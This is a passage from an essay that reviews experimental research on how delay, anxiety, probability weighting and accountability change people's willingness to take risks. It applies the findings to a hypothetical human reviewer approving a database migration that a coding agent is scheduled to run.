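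The migration's 12% chance of failure is above both limits, so this reviewer would refuse it on either day. Anyone even slightly risk-averse at a distance would also refuse it, because it loses money on average. Distance can raise the reviewer's limit towards the break-even point, a 9.1% chance of failure, but not beyond it. The model therefore predicts that people who decide early will pass up fewer good bets, but not that they will take bad ones, unless they enjoy distant risks.

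The model also doesn't specify when a risk stops being distant. Eisenbach and Schmalz treat all delayed risks alike, because most experiments had compared an immediate risk with a delayed one. If an agent is due to run on Friday, a reviewer deciding on Monday should then accept as much risk as one deciding a month earlier, and either could become more cautious on Friday morning or only a minute before the agent starts.

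They also limit the model to two periods, because with three or more, a person who used different functions for near and distant money would also change their mind about savings plans that involve no risk. The standard framework can prevent this only if v and u are the same function apart from scale, which removes the effect the model is supposed to capture. Andries and colleagues (2024), in *Horizon-dependent risk aversion and the timing and pricing of uncertainty*, use a different framework in which risk aversion falls as the horizon lengthens. They built it to explain prices in financial markets, but it also fits the Trento results better, where the share of students choosing the long shot kept rising up to six months.

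Experience may reduce the effect. Novice parachutists become more anxious as the jump approaches, while experts react less strongly. An engineer who has overseen forty migrations might similarly give nearly the same answer on Monday and on Friday night.

### Paying to be held to a decision

On Monday, the reviewer may or may not foresee that they will be nervous on Friday. Eisenbach and Schmalz call people who foresee this sophisticated and people who don't naive.

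Suppose a migration has a 5% chance of failure, which is between the invented reviewer's two limits. On Monday, approving it is worth as much to the reviewer as a certain gain of 2.8 units. On Friday, it would feel as bad as a certain loss of 6.9 units. A naive reviewer expects to go through with the migration, so they see no reason to give up anything for a commitment. A sophisticated reviewer knows on Monday that they will call it off, and would give up as much as 2.8 units to make cancelling impossible.

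Eisenbach and Schmalz apply this idea to investors who pay a manager to hold shares they would be too nervous to hold themselves. The arrangement helps only if the investor can't easily undo it. They suggest that this is one reason mutual funds still charge redemption fees and hedge funds make investors wait for withdrawals. The wait also makes the risk distant again, since a nervous investor who asks for the money today will receive it only later, at whatever it is worth then.

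Claude Code's automated review offers a similar way to commit in advance. A reviewer who expects to become anxious might choose it over approving each edit, partly to stop themselves from interfering with the migration on Friday night. But most people probably choose it to save time, so the choice alone would be poor evidence of anxiety. It's also a weak commitment if the user can still interrupt the agent.

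The effect of approving early may depend heavily on whether the approval is binding. In Jones and Johnson's drug trial, the difference between next-day and immediate doses disappeared when volunteers could revisit their choice the next day. Eisenbach and Schmalz suggest that some volunteers anticipated changing their minds. If reviewers behaved the same way, they would accept more risk when approving early if the approval was binding, and this effect would fade if they could revoke it. Reviewers who approve lightly because they can always say no later would show the opposite pattern.

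The model also predicts that people will buy extra protection just before they face a risk. Eisenbach and Schmalz point to the flight insurance that American airports sold just before departure between the 1950s and 1970s. In the early 1960s, one group of underwriters collected $3.4 million in premiums for this insurance and paid out $1.4 million. A traveller who already has a sensible amount of cheaper life insurance should not want more at that price. But the traveller bought the life insurance long before the flight and is offered the flight insurance when it is about to leave. Similarly, a reviewer who turned down a second backup as too expensive on Monday might pay extra for one on Friday night.

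### Aims without details

Construal-level theory offers an explanation that relies less on emotion. A year before a wedding, people think of well-dressed guests and the couple's love for each other. The day before, they think about what to wear and how to get from the hotel to the ceremony. According to the theory, people's thoughts shift from aims to details in the same way whenever an event becomes closer in time or space, more likely, or more closely connected with themselves.

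On Monday, a reviewer might think of the migration as the move to a faster database. By Friday evening, the same reviewer might wonder whether anyone has tried restoring the backup. If reviewers approve plans mostly because of their aims and refuse them mostly because of their details, they will approve more plans when they decide early.

Sagristano, Trope and Liberman applied the theory to gambling by treating the prize as the aim and the odds as a detail. With distance, the prize should matter more and the odds less, which would make bets with large prizes and poor odds more attractive. Savadori and Mittone found support for half of this prediction in one of their experiments with imaginary money. With a delay, people thought less highly of the 60% chance of winning €14, but no more highly of the €400 prize.

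The theory's prediction for the migration is less clear. In the gambles, the worst result was to win little or nothing, but in the migration the largest amount at stake is a loss. If distance makes amounts matter more and odds matter less, the possible loss of 100 units should matter more on Monday. A reviewer who ignored the odds and gave both results equal weight would expect to lose 45 units on average, instead of 3.2, and would refuse even more firmly. The theory predicts a bolder reviewer only if people think of the new database as the aim and the damaged records as a detail. That is plausible, since an agent's plan mostly describes what should happen, but it is an extra assumption.

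The replication by Calderon and colleagues, which involved 78 laboratories, also found little support for the theory's basic claim. To test the effect of distance in time, the laboratories repeated a 1998 experiment that had only 32 participants. People imagined doing 19 everyday things either tomorrow or next year, and picked one of two descriptions for each. Locking a door, for instance, could be described as "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house".

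The difference was 0.08 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.16), compared with 0.92 in the original study. People chose an average of 9.41 abstract descriptions for next year and 9.09 for tomorrow, a difference of about a third of one answer. Five of the 19 activities showed a clear effect in the predicted direction, and five showed a clear effect in the opposite direction. An experiment would need about 4,900 participants to have a good chance of detecting an effect this small, and none of the 100 earlier experiments that Calderon and colleagues examined had close to that many.

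Tests of the theory's other distances gave it no stronger support. Spatial distance and likelihood made almost no difference to how abstract people's answers were. Social distance made answers less abstract, but the abstract descriptions also sounded more positive, and adjusting for that removed the difference.

Supporters of the theory have objected to the test. According to the commentary *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, many participants were inattentive or were not native speakers of the language they were tested in, and some translations lost the intended meaning. It also says some manipulations of distance were confusing, weak, or mixed up with how positive the descriptions sounded. It reports that a reanalysis of some of the data and a new replication both show an effect of distance in time. A second commentary, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological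 Theories*, raises further concerns about design and measurement, and proposes that psychologists revise theories as evidence accumulates instead of declaring them successes or failures.

The replication team doesn't seem to have published a reply, but its original report includes checks relevant to several of these points. In the experiment on time, 21.5% of participants answered incorrectly when asked when the activities were due to happen. Excluding them left the estimate at 0.08, but the confidence interval then just included zero. Adjusting for how positive the descriptions sounded raised the estimate to 0.12. The effect did not vary detectably between laboratory and online sessions, or by country or language, so poor translation is unlikely to be the main problem. However, these comparisons can't show how individual non-native speakers coped.

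To check how strong the manipulation was, Calderon and colleagues asked people from the other experiments how distant "tomorrow" and "next year" felt. The ratings differed by about one standard deviation, and laboratories where they differed more did not find larger effects on abstraction. The critics answer that these ratings did not check the manipulation that participants experienced. The team also acknowledges that the questionnaire covers only one kind of abstraction, the difference between why people do something and how they do it.

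The test measured abstraction, not risk-taking, but it still limits how far abstraction could explain any effect of delay on risk-taking. In Trento, the shift towards the long shot between same-day play and play six months later was equivalent to roughly 0.8 standard deviations. The multilab estimates suggest that distance makes thinking more abstract by about 0.1 standard deviations. Even if each standard deviation of abstraction raised risk-taking by a full standard deviation, distance would raise risk-taking by only about 0.1 standard deviations this way. Something else must account for most of the Trento shift, unless the questionnaire misses most of the change in how people think.

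### A plan that may never run

Epper and Fehr-Duda start by observing that anything in the future may fail to happen. A traveller with a ticket for a transatlantic flight can still miss it because the taxi is late or the passport is at home. They write s for the chance that nothing like this goes wrong in one period, so the chance that nothing goes wrong over t periods is s^t.

Doubt about whether a prize will be paid can lead people to take more risk only when combined with probability weighting, the tendency to treat stated probabilities as larger or smaller than they are when choosing. If people took probabilities at face value, a one-in-five chance that a prize will never be paid would lower the value of a risky prize and a safe one by the same proportion, so their preference between the two wouldn't change.

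Many people prefer a certain 30 to an 80% chance of 40, but prefer a 20% chance of 40 to a 25% chance of 30, even though the second choice only divides the chances in the first by four. Certainty seems to have a special appeal, and when neither option is certain, people lean toward the larger prize. Delay has a similar effect in this model, because an amount promised for three months from now is not quite certain.

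Now take a lottery that pays a larger prize with probability p and a smaller one otherwise. After t periods, the chance of receiving the larger prize is ps^t and the chance of receiving anything is s^t. Let u₁ and u₂ be the values of the two prizes, let nothing be worth zero, and let w(p) be the weight that a person gives to a probability p. Apart from ordinary discounting, the lottery is worth

(u₁ − u₂)w(ps^t) + u₂w(s^t) = w(s^t) × [(u₁ − u₂) × w(ps^t)/w(s^t) + u₂].

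The factor in front of the brackets also multiplies the value of any sure amount due on the same day, so it doesn't affect the choice between the gamble and the sure amount. That choice depends on the observed weight on the larger prize, w(ps^t)/w(s^t), which equals w(p) when there is no delay.

A formula proposed by the economist Drazen Prelec gives numbers for this:

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^0.65).

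The weighting function w gives small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. For an even chance with no delay, w(0.5) is about 0.45. If s^t, the chance of any payment after the delay, is 0.8, the chance of the larger prize falls to 0.4. Since w(0.4) is 0.389 and w(0.8) is 0.686, the observed weight is 0.389/0.686, or about 0.57. The person behaves as if the odds had improved, although the added doubt has made the larger prize less likely.

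| Chance of the better result | Weight with no delay | Weight when s^t = 0.8 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.23 | 31% |
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.57 | 25% |
| 88% | 0.77 | 0.88 | 14% |

The increase is proportionally largest for lotteries with a small chance of winning, which fits the choices in Trento. The model also fits the second Warsaw experiment, in which students became more cautious when the lottery was delayed but the sure amount was available at once. In that case, only the lottery's payout might never arrive, though ordinary impatience would also explain the result.

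Two other findings favour this explanation. Epper and Fehr-Duda cite work by Abdellaoui and colleagues as evidence that delay changes the weights people give to probabilities rather than how they value money, which is what changes in Eisenbach and Schmalz's model. Epper and Fehr-Duda also report that how uncertain people said the future seemed was related to the survival chances estimated from their choices.

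At first sight, this is worrying for the migration, because a delay makes the reviewer give less weight to the 12% chance of damaged records. The weight falls from 0.23 with no delay to 0.12 when s^t is 0.8. If the reviewer values each unit equally, the highest chance of failure they would accept rises from 2.7% to 8.8%. Epper and Fehr-Duda prove that in their model the weight on the worst result always falls as the delay grows.

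But the proof assumes that if something goes wrong, the person ends up with less than the worst prize. This is reasonable for a lottery, where the alternative to a small prize is no prize. If someone cancels the migration on Thursday, though, the company still has its old database, which is far better than damaged records. The possible results, from best to worst, are a successful migration, a cancelled one and a failed one.

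Let q be the chance of failure if the migration runs. The reviewer approves when

10 × w((1 − q)s^t) > 100 × [1 − w(1 − qs^t)].

With Prelec's formula and s^t = 0.8, the highest acceptable chance of failure is about 2.0%, compared with 2.7% when the migration is certain to run, so the possibility of cancellation makes the reviewer slightly more cautious. That possibility lowers both the large chance of success and the small chance of disaster by a fifth, but the small chance loses a smaller share of its weight than the large one does. The reviewer therefore discounts the gain more than the harm.

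So the explanation that best accounts for the lottery experiments gives little reason to expect reviewers to be reckless about plans that may be called off. It would predict recklessness only if whatever might go wrong before Friday were worse for the company than damaged records.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

Some changes to the situation should affect reviewers' decisions under only one of these explanations. Suppose reviewers learn on Monday that the migration will definitely run on Friday. If they accept more risk on Monday because they are unsure about the future, this assurance should remove most of the difference between deciding on Monday and deciding on Friday. Under the other two explanations the difference should remain, because an anxious reviewer would still be calmer on Monday, and a reviewer who focuses on the aims of distant plans would still focus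 on them.

Making reviewers consider the details should have the most effect if construal-level theory is the right explanation. If they had to go through each command and explain how they would restore the records after a failure, those deciding on Monday should become about as strict as those deciding on Friday night. If anxiety is the cause, the Monday group should still be more lenient, though a vivid account of what could go wrong might frighten people on both days.

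Another way to test the explanations is to vary the stakes. Even a risk-averse person values each extra unit almost equally when the amounts are very small, so in Eisenbach and Schmalz's model delay should make almost no difference when only pennies are at stake. Under probability weighting, delay should have the same effect at any stake. Probability weighting also predicts that willingness to take risks grows with each added period of delay, quickly at first and then more slowly, while the simple anxiety model predicts a single jump once the risk is no longer imminent.

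Willingness to pay for a binding approval would not be strong evidence that anxiety makes people more cautious later. Probability weighting also predicts that people become more cautious as the date approaches and less can go wrong in the meantime. Anyone who foresees this has a reason to bind themselves, whether or not they feel anxious.

The Morogoro experiment is hard to explain with either the anxiety model or the probability-weighting model. Both depend on how far away the payout is, and all five of Nikolov's groups waited four weeks for theirs, so neither predicts that people would plan to stake more when they put the money in the cup later. Construal-level theory could predict it, because putting money in a cup next month is a more distant act than doing it today. But the change in abstraction found in the multilab test seems too small to raise stakes by 13% of the endowment.

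People may instead dread the act of handing over the money, separately from the result. If reviewers feel similarly about letting an agent change live records, they should be more nervous about a migration that starts in a minute than one that starts on Friday night, even if nobody will check the records until Saturday morning in either case.

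## Do people become more cautious when the moment arrives?

More than a third of the students in Atlanta accepted more risk in the later lottery, but they made both sets of choices on the same day. Nobody asked them again when the three months were up, so we don't know whether they would have become more cautious, kept to their choice, or wanted even more risk.

For a reviewer, the later answer matters at least as much as the earlier one. If Monday's approval is revocable and someone asks again on Friday night, the company's risk depends on the Friday answer. If the approval is binding, the Friday answer would show whether the company is about to do something its own reviewer would now refuse. If near risks frighten people more, the reviewer is likely to be stricter on Friday, provided that people treat the migration then as they would have treated an immediate one on Monday. They may not,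 because by Friday they have had four days to get used to the plan, prepare for it and tell their colleagues about it.

Testing this requires asking the same people the same question twice, once in advance and once when the time comes. Strack and Taubinsky (2021) note in *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency* that time-inconsistent people revise their earlier plans, so experimenters look for revisions. In an example Collins describes in *Exponential discounting anomalies*, about half of the people choosing a snack for the following week picked a healthy one. When they chose again a week later, only 25% of the men and 11% of the women did, and almost nobody switched from unhealthy to healthy. Revisions prompted by new information, such as learning that a backup is broken, don't count as inconsistency.

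### A second choice after four weeks

Muda, Niszczota and colleagues (2018) ran this kind of test with gambles in *The dissolution of temporal distance increases risk-taking*. They expected participants to become more cautious as the draw approached.

The 137 participants, mostly young adults in Lublin, Poland, each chose between a riskier and a safer lottery 40 times. In half of the pairs, the riskier lottery offered a small chance of a large prize, such as a 1% chance of 1,500 złoty (about $400) against a 50% chance of 30 złoty. In the other half, the safer lottery was almost certain to pay, such as a 99% chance of 15 złoty against a 50% chance of 30 złoty. The two lotteries in a pair had practically the same average payout, so someone who cared only about the average had no reason to prefer either.

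At the first visit, the researchers told participants that they would play the lotteries in four weeks, and that one randomly selected choice from each half would determine their payment. When participants came back, the researchers told them that they could choose again, but did not remind them of their earlier choices. After the second round, the researchers drew the lotteries and paid the winnings.

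At both visits, participants rated their feelings, and electrodes on two fingers measured skin conductance, which rises when emotion makes people sweat slightly.

| Measure | Four weeks before the draw | Just before the draw |
|---|---|---|
| Risky choices out of 20, everyone | 10.17 | 11.19 |
| Risky choices, men | 9.76 | 12.01 |
| Risky choices, women | 10.32 | 10.67 |
| Negative feelings | 1.49 | 1.70 |
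| Skin conductance, everyone | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Skin conductance, men | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Skin conductance, women | 0.20 | 0.26 |

As the researchers had predicted, negative feelings and skin conductance rose, while positive feelings stayed about the same. But participants made about one more risky choice out of 20 at the second visit (p = 0.019), although the researchers had expected fewer. The increase in risky choices did not differ significantly between the two kinds of lottery. In Trento, students had found a long shot more attractive when it was a month away, so the long shots in Lublin should have lost some appeal by the day of the draw.

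Judging by the spread of the scores, the rise was about 0.2 standard deviations. Muda and colleagues report 0.41, which they call slightly below medium, but they seem to have used a conversion meant for comparing separate groups of people.

Men accounted for most of the change between visits. They made 2.25 more risky choices at the second visit, while the change among women was small and not statistically significant. Muda and colleagues had not planned to compare the sexes, and the study included only about 50 men, so the difference needs to be tested in a new experiment before anyone relies on it.

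Participants might also have taken more risk simply because they were seeing the lotteries for the second time. To check, the researchers recruited 85 other people, who made choices for an immediate draw, did an unrelated task and then were unexpectedly asked to choose again. Their average number of risky choices hardly changed, from 10.58 to 10.80.

This makes familiarity a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out. The rise was 1.02 choices in the main experiment and 0.22 in the control experiment. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a p-value of about 0.15 for the difference. The control participants also had no four-week break. A better comparison would be with people who came back after four weeks and chose for a draw that was still four weeks away.

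### Why fear did not make people cautious

One of the two explanations Muda and colleagues offer is that people in a bad mood take risks because a big win would cheer them up. Negative feelings did rise before the draw, which is consistent with this. But people who felt worse at the second visit chose fewer long shots, and in the other half of the pairs their feelings had no significant connection with their choices. The researchers also tested whether emotional people changed more, using six personality measures and both kinds of lottery. People prone to negative moods moved towards the long shots, but this was the only significant result of the twelve and could be chance.

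The researchers prefer the other explanation, probability weighting. When a prize arouses strong feelings, a tiny chance of winning may seem larger and a near-certain win less safe. If the prizes felt more exciting on the day, a 1% chance of 1,500 złoty would become more tempting and a 99% chance of 15 złoty less reassuring. Both changes would favour the riskier lottery, so this explanation fits the rise in both halves of the experiment.

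It fits the measurements of emotion less well. Skin conductance was not related to how many risky lotteries people chose, and it rose among women, who barely changed their choices, but not among men, who took most of the extra risk. Muda and colleagues speculate that men were better at suppressing fear, or that they wanted a bigger prize to make up for the trouble of coming back, but tested neither idea.

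People felt more anxious as the draw approached but did not become more careful. This is some evidence against the theory that anxiety makes people back away from imminent risks. However, participants in Lublin could not lose money, and Muda and colleagues acknowledge that the possibility of a loss might have made them cautious. The experiment also tested only the wait for an outcome, not a delay before execution.

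### Planning to stop after a loss

Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*, compared the plans of people who could lose money with what those people later did. The details are in the researchers' 2023 working paper.

They began with the records of an online brokerage with 187,521 traders in more than 150 countries, who mostly bet on exchange rates with borrowed money. When opening a position, traders had to set a loss and a gain at which the brokerage would close it automatically. They could later move these limits or close the position themselves.

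The most common plan was to stop sooner after a loss than after a gain, for example by setting the loss limit at 10% and the gain limit at 20%. 46% of traders usually planned this way, while 32% usually did the opposite and 22% usually kept the two limits equal, which was the default setting.

They then departed from their plans. The most common response to a losing position was to move the loss limit further away, and the most common response to a winning one was to sell before it reached the gain limit. Adjusted for borrowing, the median position opened with a gain limit 3.9 percentage points wider than its loss limit and closed with a loss limit 5.5 points wider than its gain limit.

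These records alone don't prove that traders were inconsistent. Some may have had new information, although half the positions lasted less than four hours. Traders also knew they could move the limits, so they may never have taken them very seriously.

The experiments avoided both problems. In the main one, some participants could bet 50 cents on a fair coin flip up to 26 times and stop whenever they liked. Others were offered the same bets but first had to set loss and gain limits that they could not change. Everyone knew the odds, so losing a flip gave them no information about the next one.

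Of the people who set binding limits and went on to play, 84% chose a tighter limit for losses than for gains. Their average limits were a loss of $4.20 and a gain of $7.99. Under these binding plans, people who lost the first flip were about 8 to 12 percentage points less likely to keep playing past rounds three to six than people who won it. But among people who decided as they went along, those who lost the first flip were 20 to 27 points more likely to play that far than those who won it.

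That comparison is between different people, but Heimer and colleagues also followed individuals. In another experiment, 149 people set limits before finding out whether the limits would be binding. Of those who could override their limits and reached one, 80.7% went on to take more risk.

A shorter game shows why this might happen. Suppose someone can bet $1 on a fair coin up to twice, and plans to stop if they lose the first flip. The plan gives them a one-in-four chance of winning $2, a one-in-four chance of breaking even and a one-in-two chance of losing $1. Because of probability weighting, the plan can look better than a single flip.

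After the first flip, the long shot is gone. A winner can keep $1 or flip again for $2 or nothing, and many people prefer the sure gain. A loser can accept the $1 loss or flip again to either break even or lose $2, and many people would rather gamble. So the winner stops early and the loser carries on, although both had planned the opposite.

Another result supports this explanation. Heimer and colleagues offered people single lotteries, one that copied the pattern of results from the plans and one that copied the pattern from actual play. Of the people who took a risk, 77% chose the lottery based on the plans.

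### Does a binding limit make people bolder?

In the main experiment, 94 of the 99 people with binding limits chose to start betting, compared with 81 of the 99 who decided round by round. Heimer and colleagues conclude from this 13-point difference that some people know they will stray from their plans and are more willing to begin when binding limits prevent this.

But people were just as willing to start when they could override their limits. Heimer and colleagues call this an "illusion of commitment", meaning that people expect to keep to a limit even when they won't. Writing down a plan may also make a gamble more attractive, whether or not the plan is binding.

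On either reading, a safeguard could lead a reviewer to accept more risk without making the company safer. Suppose Monday's plan for the migration says that the agent will stop if more than 100 records fail to copy. The reviewer might accept worse odds because of that rule, then, when the agent reaches the limit on Friday night, raise it to 500. This is an inference from coin flips and currency trades, but a reviewer who can change a stopping rule is in much the same position as the traders.

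The wording of the question may make people more cautious. In a further experiment, 160 people played one round and then stated the most they were willing to lose and to gain in total, including that round's result. The gains they named were nearly three times as large as the losses, whether they had just won or lost, so they again intended to stop sooner after losing. A reviewer who is asked on Friday night "How many damaged records in total would you accept?" might therefore give a stricter answer than one who is asked "Shall I continue?"

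### Losing one's nerve

The evidence that people back out is clearer when the prospect is embarrassing. Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues (2010), in *The Illusion of Courage in Self-Predictions*, offered students $2 to tell their class a funny story five days later. In the group that answered under ordinary conditions, 10 of 30 agreed. When the researchers asked again on the day, six of those 10 backed out and none of the other 20 volunteered, leaving 4 of the 30 willing.

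Another 31 students watched a frightening clip from *The Shining* before they first answered. Only two agreed to tell a story, and neither was still willing on the day. The film had nothing to do with public speaking, so the fear itself seems to have made students less willing. Van Boven and colleagues argue that calm people underestimate how much fear will affect them later, and so promise more than they will do.

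They found a similar gap between hypothetical and real offers. In one experiment, 17 of 52 students thought they would dance alone in front of their class for $2 if someone really offered, but only 2 of 61 agreed when the offer was real. *The illusion of courage in social predictions* (Van Boven, Loewenstein and Dunning, 2005) reports an earlier experiment in which 31% were willing to mime for $5 when the offer was hypothetical and 15% when it was real. Neither experiment involved a delay, so only the funny-story experiment shows people changing their minds as the event approached, and its main result comes from 30 students.

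The study also doesn't test the kind of risk that matters for the migration. Someone who tells a joke to a group may well get a laugh, but they are almost sure to feel exposed while telling it. Students may have backed out to avoid that feeling rather than because they had reconsidered a gamble.

One follow-up result suggests that fear doesn't make people refuse everything. After the frightening clip, 12% of students said they would dance for $5, compared with 28% of those who had not yet seen it, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. The clip made almost no difference to how many would type up recorded interviews for the same money (45% against 50%). Approving a plan at a desk may be more like typing than dancing, in which case fear may have little effect on it.

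### Plans for labour

Medical decisions are a more serious example, but the evidence is harder to interpret. Raynes-Greenow, Nassar and colleagues (2010), in *Assisting informed decision making for labour analgesia*, followed 596 first-time mothers in Sydney. Their trial compared two ways of informing women about pain relief, and they also recorded the women's plans in late pregnancy and what they used during labour. How the women were informed made no difference to the pain relief they used.

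About 6% definitely planned to have an epidural, an injection near the spine that numbs the lower body, but roughly a third received one. For opioid drugs, 1.5% definitely planned to take them and 22% did.

Loss of courage when the pain begins may explain some of this, but these women had never been in labour and were learning how much it hurt, which was highly relevant to their decisions. More than half had also told the researchers beforehand that they had made some choices but were willing to reconsider.

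Some outcomes were also outside the women's control. Nearly a quarter had a caesarean, and some had an epidural for medical reasons. Only 75% of the women who definitely planned to have a support person with them had one, and losing their nerve probably had little to do with it.

The choice was mainly about pain, and it isn't obvious which option was more cautious. An epidural relieves pain but has its own risks, so a woman who changed her mind and chose one might have been accepting more medical risk.

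### When people retreat and when they go further

The people who backed out most clearly were about to do something unpleasant themselves, and backing out cost them only $2. Those who took more risk than planned had usually just lost money, and stopping would have made the loss final. The participants in Lublin had not lost anything or agreed to perform in public, and they took slightly more risk. So a risk coming closer does not by itself make people cautious.

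Before the migration starts at eleven on Friday night, the reviewer has lost nothing, and the agent will do the work. If the reviewer withdraws approval, they will most likely do so in the last few minutes, when approving may start to feel like something they are doing rather than something they agreed to. Embarrassment could push them either way, because a failed migration would embarrass the person who approved it, but cancelling after colleagues have stayed late to help might be embarrassing too.

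Once the agent has damaged some of the records, the reviewer's position is more like the traders'. Stopping means accepting the damage and explaining it on Saturday morning, while continuing offers a chance that the rest of the migration will go well and the agent can repair the records afterwards. A reviewer who planned on Monday to stop at the first sign of trouble may be tempted to let the agent carry on.

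## Does the effect hold when people decide for others or do not know the odds?

In most of the money experiments, people gambled for themselves, and the researchers told them the odds. The reviewer of Friday's migration decides for a company, which would bear most of the loss. If the agent damages the records, a manager will probably ask the reviewer why they approved the plan. The reviewer also has to guess the chance of failure, because a real plan would not include the 12% figure.

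### Rolling a die for a stranger

In *Risk taking on behalf of others*, Cappelen, Sørensen and colleagues (2025) asked 2,019 adults in Norway to choose how a stranger's pay would be set. The details here come from an earlier version of the study in Xu's doctoral thesis, *Decision making on behalf of others*. Each participant considered four dice, picked at random from a set of ten, and for each die chose seven times between rolling it and a sure amount. One die, for example, paid 240 kroner (about €24) on a five or a six and nothing otherwise, and the sure amounts offered instead ranged from 20 to 140 kroner.

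The researchers carried out one choice for every fifth participant. They later recruited the strangers, who did a small task and received the result on top of a fixed $1 payment. Participants had no money of their own at stake and differed only in when they would learn the result.

| When the participant would learn the result | Choices in favour of the die | Difference from "at once" (points) | 95% interval |
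|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 44.0% | – | – |
| After a week | 44.9% | +0.9 | −2.2 to 4.0 |
| After three months | 44.8% | +0.8 | −2.1 to 3.7 |
| Never | 43.4% | −0.6 | −3.7 to 2.5 |

The intervals are calculated from the standard errors in the thesis. Cappelen, Sørensen and colleagues (2019) predicted in their analysis plan for *Risk taking on behalf of others* that there would be more risk-taking at three months than at one week, but they found no sign of it.

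With about 500 people in each group, the experiment could have detected a large effect. In Trento, a three-month delay raised the share of students choosing the long shot by 22 percentage points. An effect of that size is far outside the Norwegian interval, although the lotteries were very different. But the Norwegian result is compatible with the smaller effect in Atlanta, where students chose the risky lottery about 2 percentage points more often when it was three months away.

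The thesis also fitted a statistical model of how people made their choices. The typical participant seemed slightly more willing to take risks in the three-month and "never" groups, but other differences between people cancelled this out in the averages. In the 2025 version, Cappelen and colleagues report no differences in the decision process either, so the slight difference in the thesis probably meant little.

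### Only the news came later

The strangers in every group were paid at the same time, about five months after the choice. The computer drew the results at the end of each session, so for the delayed groups only the text message came later. The experiment therefore varied when the person deciding heard the result, but not when anyone carried out the choice or when the money arrived.

In the migration example, this is like running the agent on Friday night in every case, with the reviewer learning the outcome on Saturday, next month or never. The Norwegian result suggests that when the reviewer learns the outcome makes little difference to what they approve. It can't show whether the reviewer would be stricter about a migration starting in a minute, because even the participants who learned their outcome at once were deciding about a payment five months away.

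For the same reason, the result is weak evidence against some explanations for the effect of delay. Epper and Fehr-Duda's model relies on the chance that a distant payment never arrives, and that chance was the same in all four groups. The study is a better test of the anxiety explanation, since people might dread hearing that they had cost a stranger money. But only 3% of participants described themselves as anxious and 12% as worried, while more than half were hopeful or excited, so there was little fear for delay to reduce.

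The experiment had other limits. Participants could not lose money, and about a quarter of those assigned to a group dropped out, at similar rates in each group. For 11% of the dice, participants chose a small sure amount over the die but chose the die over a larger sure amount, which is inconsistent whatever their attitude to risk. Careless answers like these tend to make small effects harder to detect.

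Participants' own willingness to take risks mattered much more than the delay. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of willingness was associated with choosing the die about 5 percentage points more often. Participants' beliefs about other people's willingness made almost no difference. If reviewers behave similarly, a company may change the risk it accepts more by changing who reviews a plan than by changing when the reviewer learns the outcome.

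### Other people's money

Even without a delay, researchers disagree about whether people are more careful when they decide for others. Eriksen, Kvaløy and Luzuriaga (2017), in *Risk-taking on Behalf of Others*, found a weak tendency to take less risk with someone else's money, though their participants believed other people did the opposite. The journal version, *Risk taking on behalf of others*, lists four earlier studies that found more risk-taking for others, three that found no difference and five that found less.

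According to Xu, Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney's 2019 meta-analysis of 49 studies found no overall difference in risk-taking between people deciding for themselves and people deciding for others. But people took less risk for themselves than for others when the choice was presented in terms of gains, and more when it was presented in terms of losses. The migration combines a small gain with a large loss, so this pattern doesn't give a clear prediction for it.

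Most of that research used students or other members of the public. Mayiwar (2025), in *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing*, ran four preregistered experiments with 1,337 working people in Norway. They included financial advisers, who chose between pension investments, and managers in local government and a hospital, who chose between plans for layoffs. Each person decided either for themselves or for someone else. Mayiwar found no consistent difference between the two groups in the risks they took, how emotional they felt, or how much they relied on intuition.

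In all four experiments, people took more risk when the options were described as losses than when the same options were described as gains, whoever they were deciding for. An overseer might therefore be more likely to approve a risky plan if it describes refusal as losing the new database than if it describes refusal as keeping the old one. However, the choices in the experiments were hypothetical and had no real consequences.

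In *I Choose For You*, Agranov, Echenique and Saito (2026) argue that this lack of cost distorts many of the results. They first found a sure sum that each of 300 American participants considered as good as a given lottery for themselves. They then measured how much of their own money participants would give up for a stranger to get a scaled-up version of the sum, and how much for a scaled-up version of the lottery. Someone who would give up $6 for the stranger's sure sum but only $5 for the lottery is more cautious for the stranger than for themselves.

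On average, participants were more cautious for the stranger. When the same people made the usual kind of choice, which cost them nothing, the results pointed toward less caution for the stranger. This difference in method may explain part of the disagreement in the literature.

However, caution on someone else's behalf isn't always kind. Agranov and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Exley in which people gave less to a charity when its payoff was uncertain, apparently using the risk as an excuse. In *Antisocial motives explain increased risk aversion for others in decisions from experience*, participants learned the odds by trying the options. Only those whom a separate test had classified as antisocial were more cautious for others than for themselves, and only when the risky option paid more on average. A reviewer might similarly refuse a good plan because supervising it would be inconvenient,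 and describe the decision as prudent.

These studies compare deciding for oneself with deciding for others, which is a separate question from delay. A reviewer could be more cautious with the company's money than with their own and still accept more risk when approving a plan well ahead than just before execution. But if people accept more risk when it is distant because they feel less afraid, the effect of delay should be weaker in a reviewer who has little to lose personally and so is less afraid to begin with.

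### Answering for the decision

The reviewer may have little money at stake but still have a reputation to protect. Suppose a successful migration earns the reviewer credit worth C to them, and a failed one brings blame worth B. If they care only about these, and weigh them in proportion to their odds, they approve when the chance of failure is below

C / (B + C).

If credit and blame are worth 10 and 100, the same as the company's gain and loss, the limit is 9.1%, which is also the company's break-even point. If the manager hardly notices a successful migration, so credit is worth only 2, the limit falls to 2.0%. Blame can therefore make a reviewer much more cautious than the company would like.

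Studies mostly suggest that people are more cautious when they are responsible for others. Xu cites experiments by Charness and Jackson (2009) and by Bolton, Ockenfels and Stauf (2015) in which people took less risk when others would share the consequences. Accountability may also make people more consistent. Mayiwar describes Philip Tetlock's theory that people who expect to justify a decision are often less prone to common biases. If boldness about distant risks is a bias, reviewers who have to explain their approval should show less of it.

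That depends on which answer is easier to defend. Xu also describes Stone and Allgaier's theory that people deciding for others take more risk when those around them value risk-taking, and less when those people disapprove of it. A reviewer at a company that values fast releases may find a delay harder to explain than a failure.

Postponing credit and blame by the same amount leaves the limit in the formula unchanged. Delay makes a difference if the credit comes first. For example, the team that wants the new database may thank the reviewer on Monday, while any blame would not come until Saturday. An impatient reviewer would give that later blame less weight. The gap can be much longer with a standing rule. Someone who writes a rule in January and changes jobs in March may never be blamed for what an agent does under it in April.

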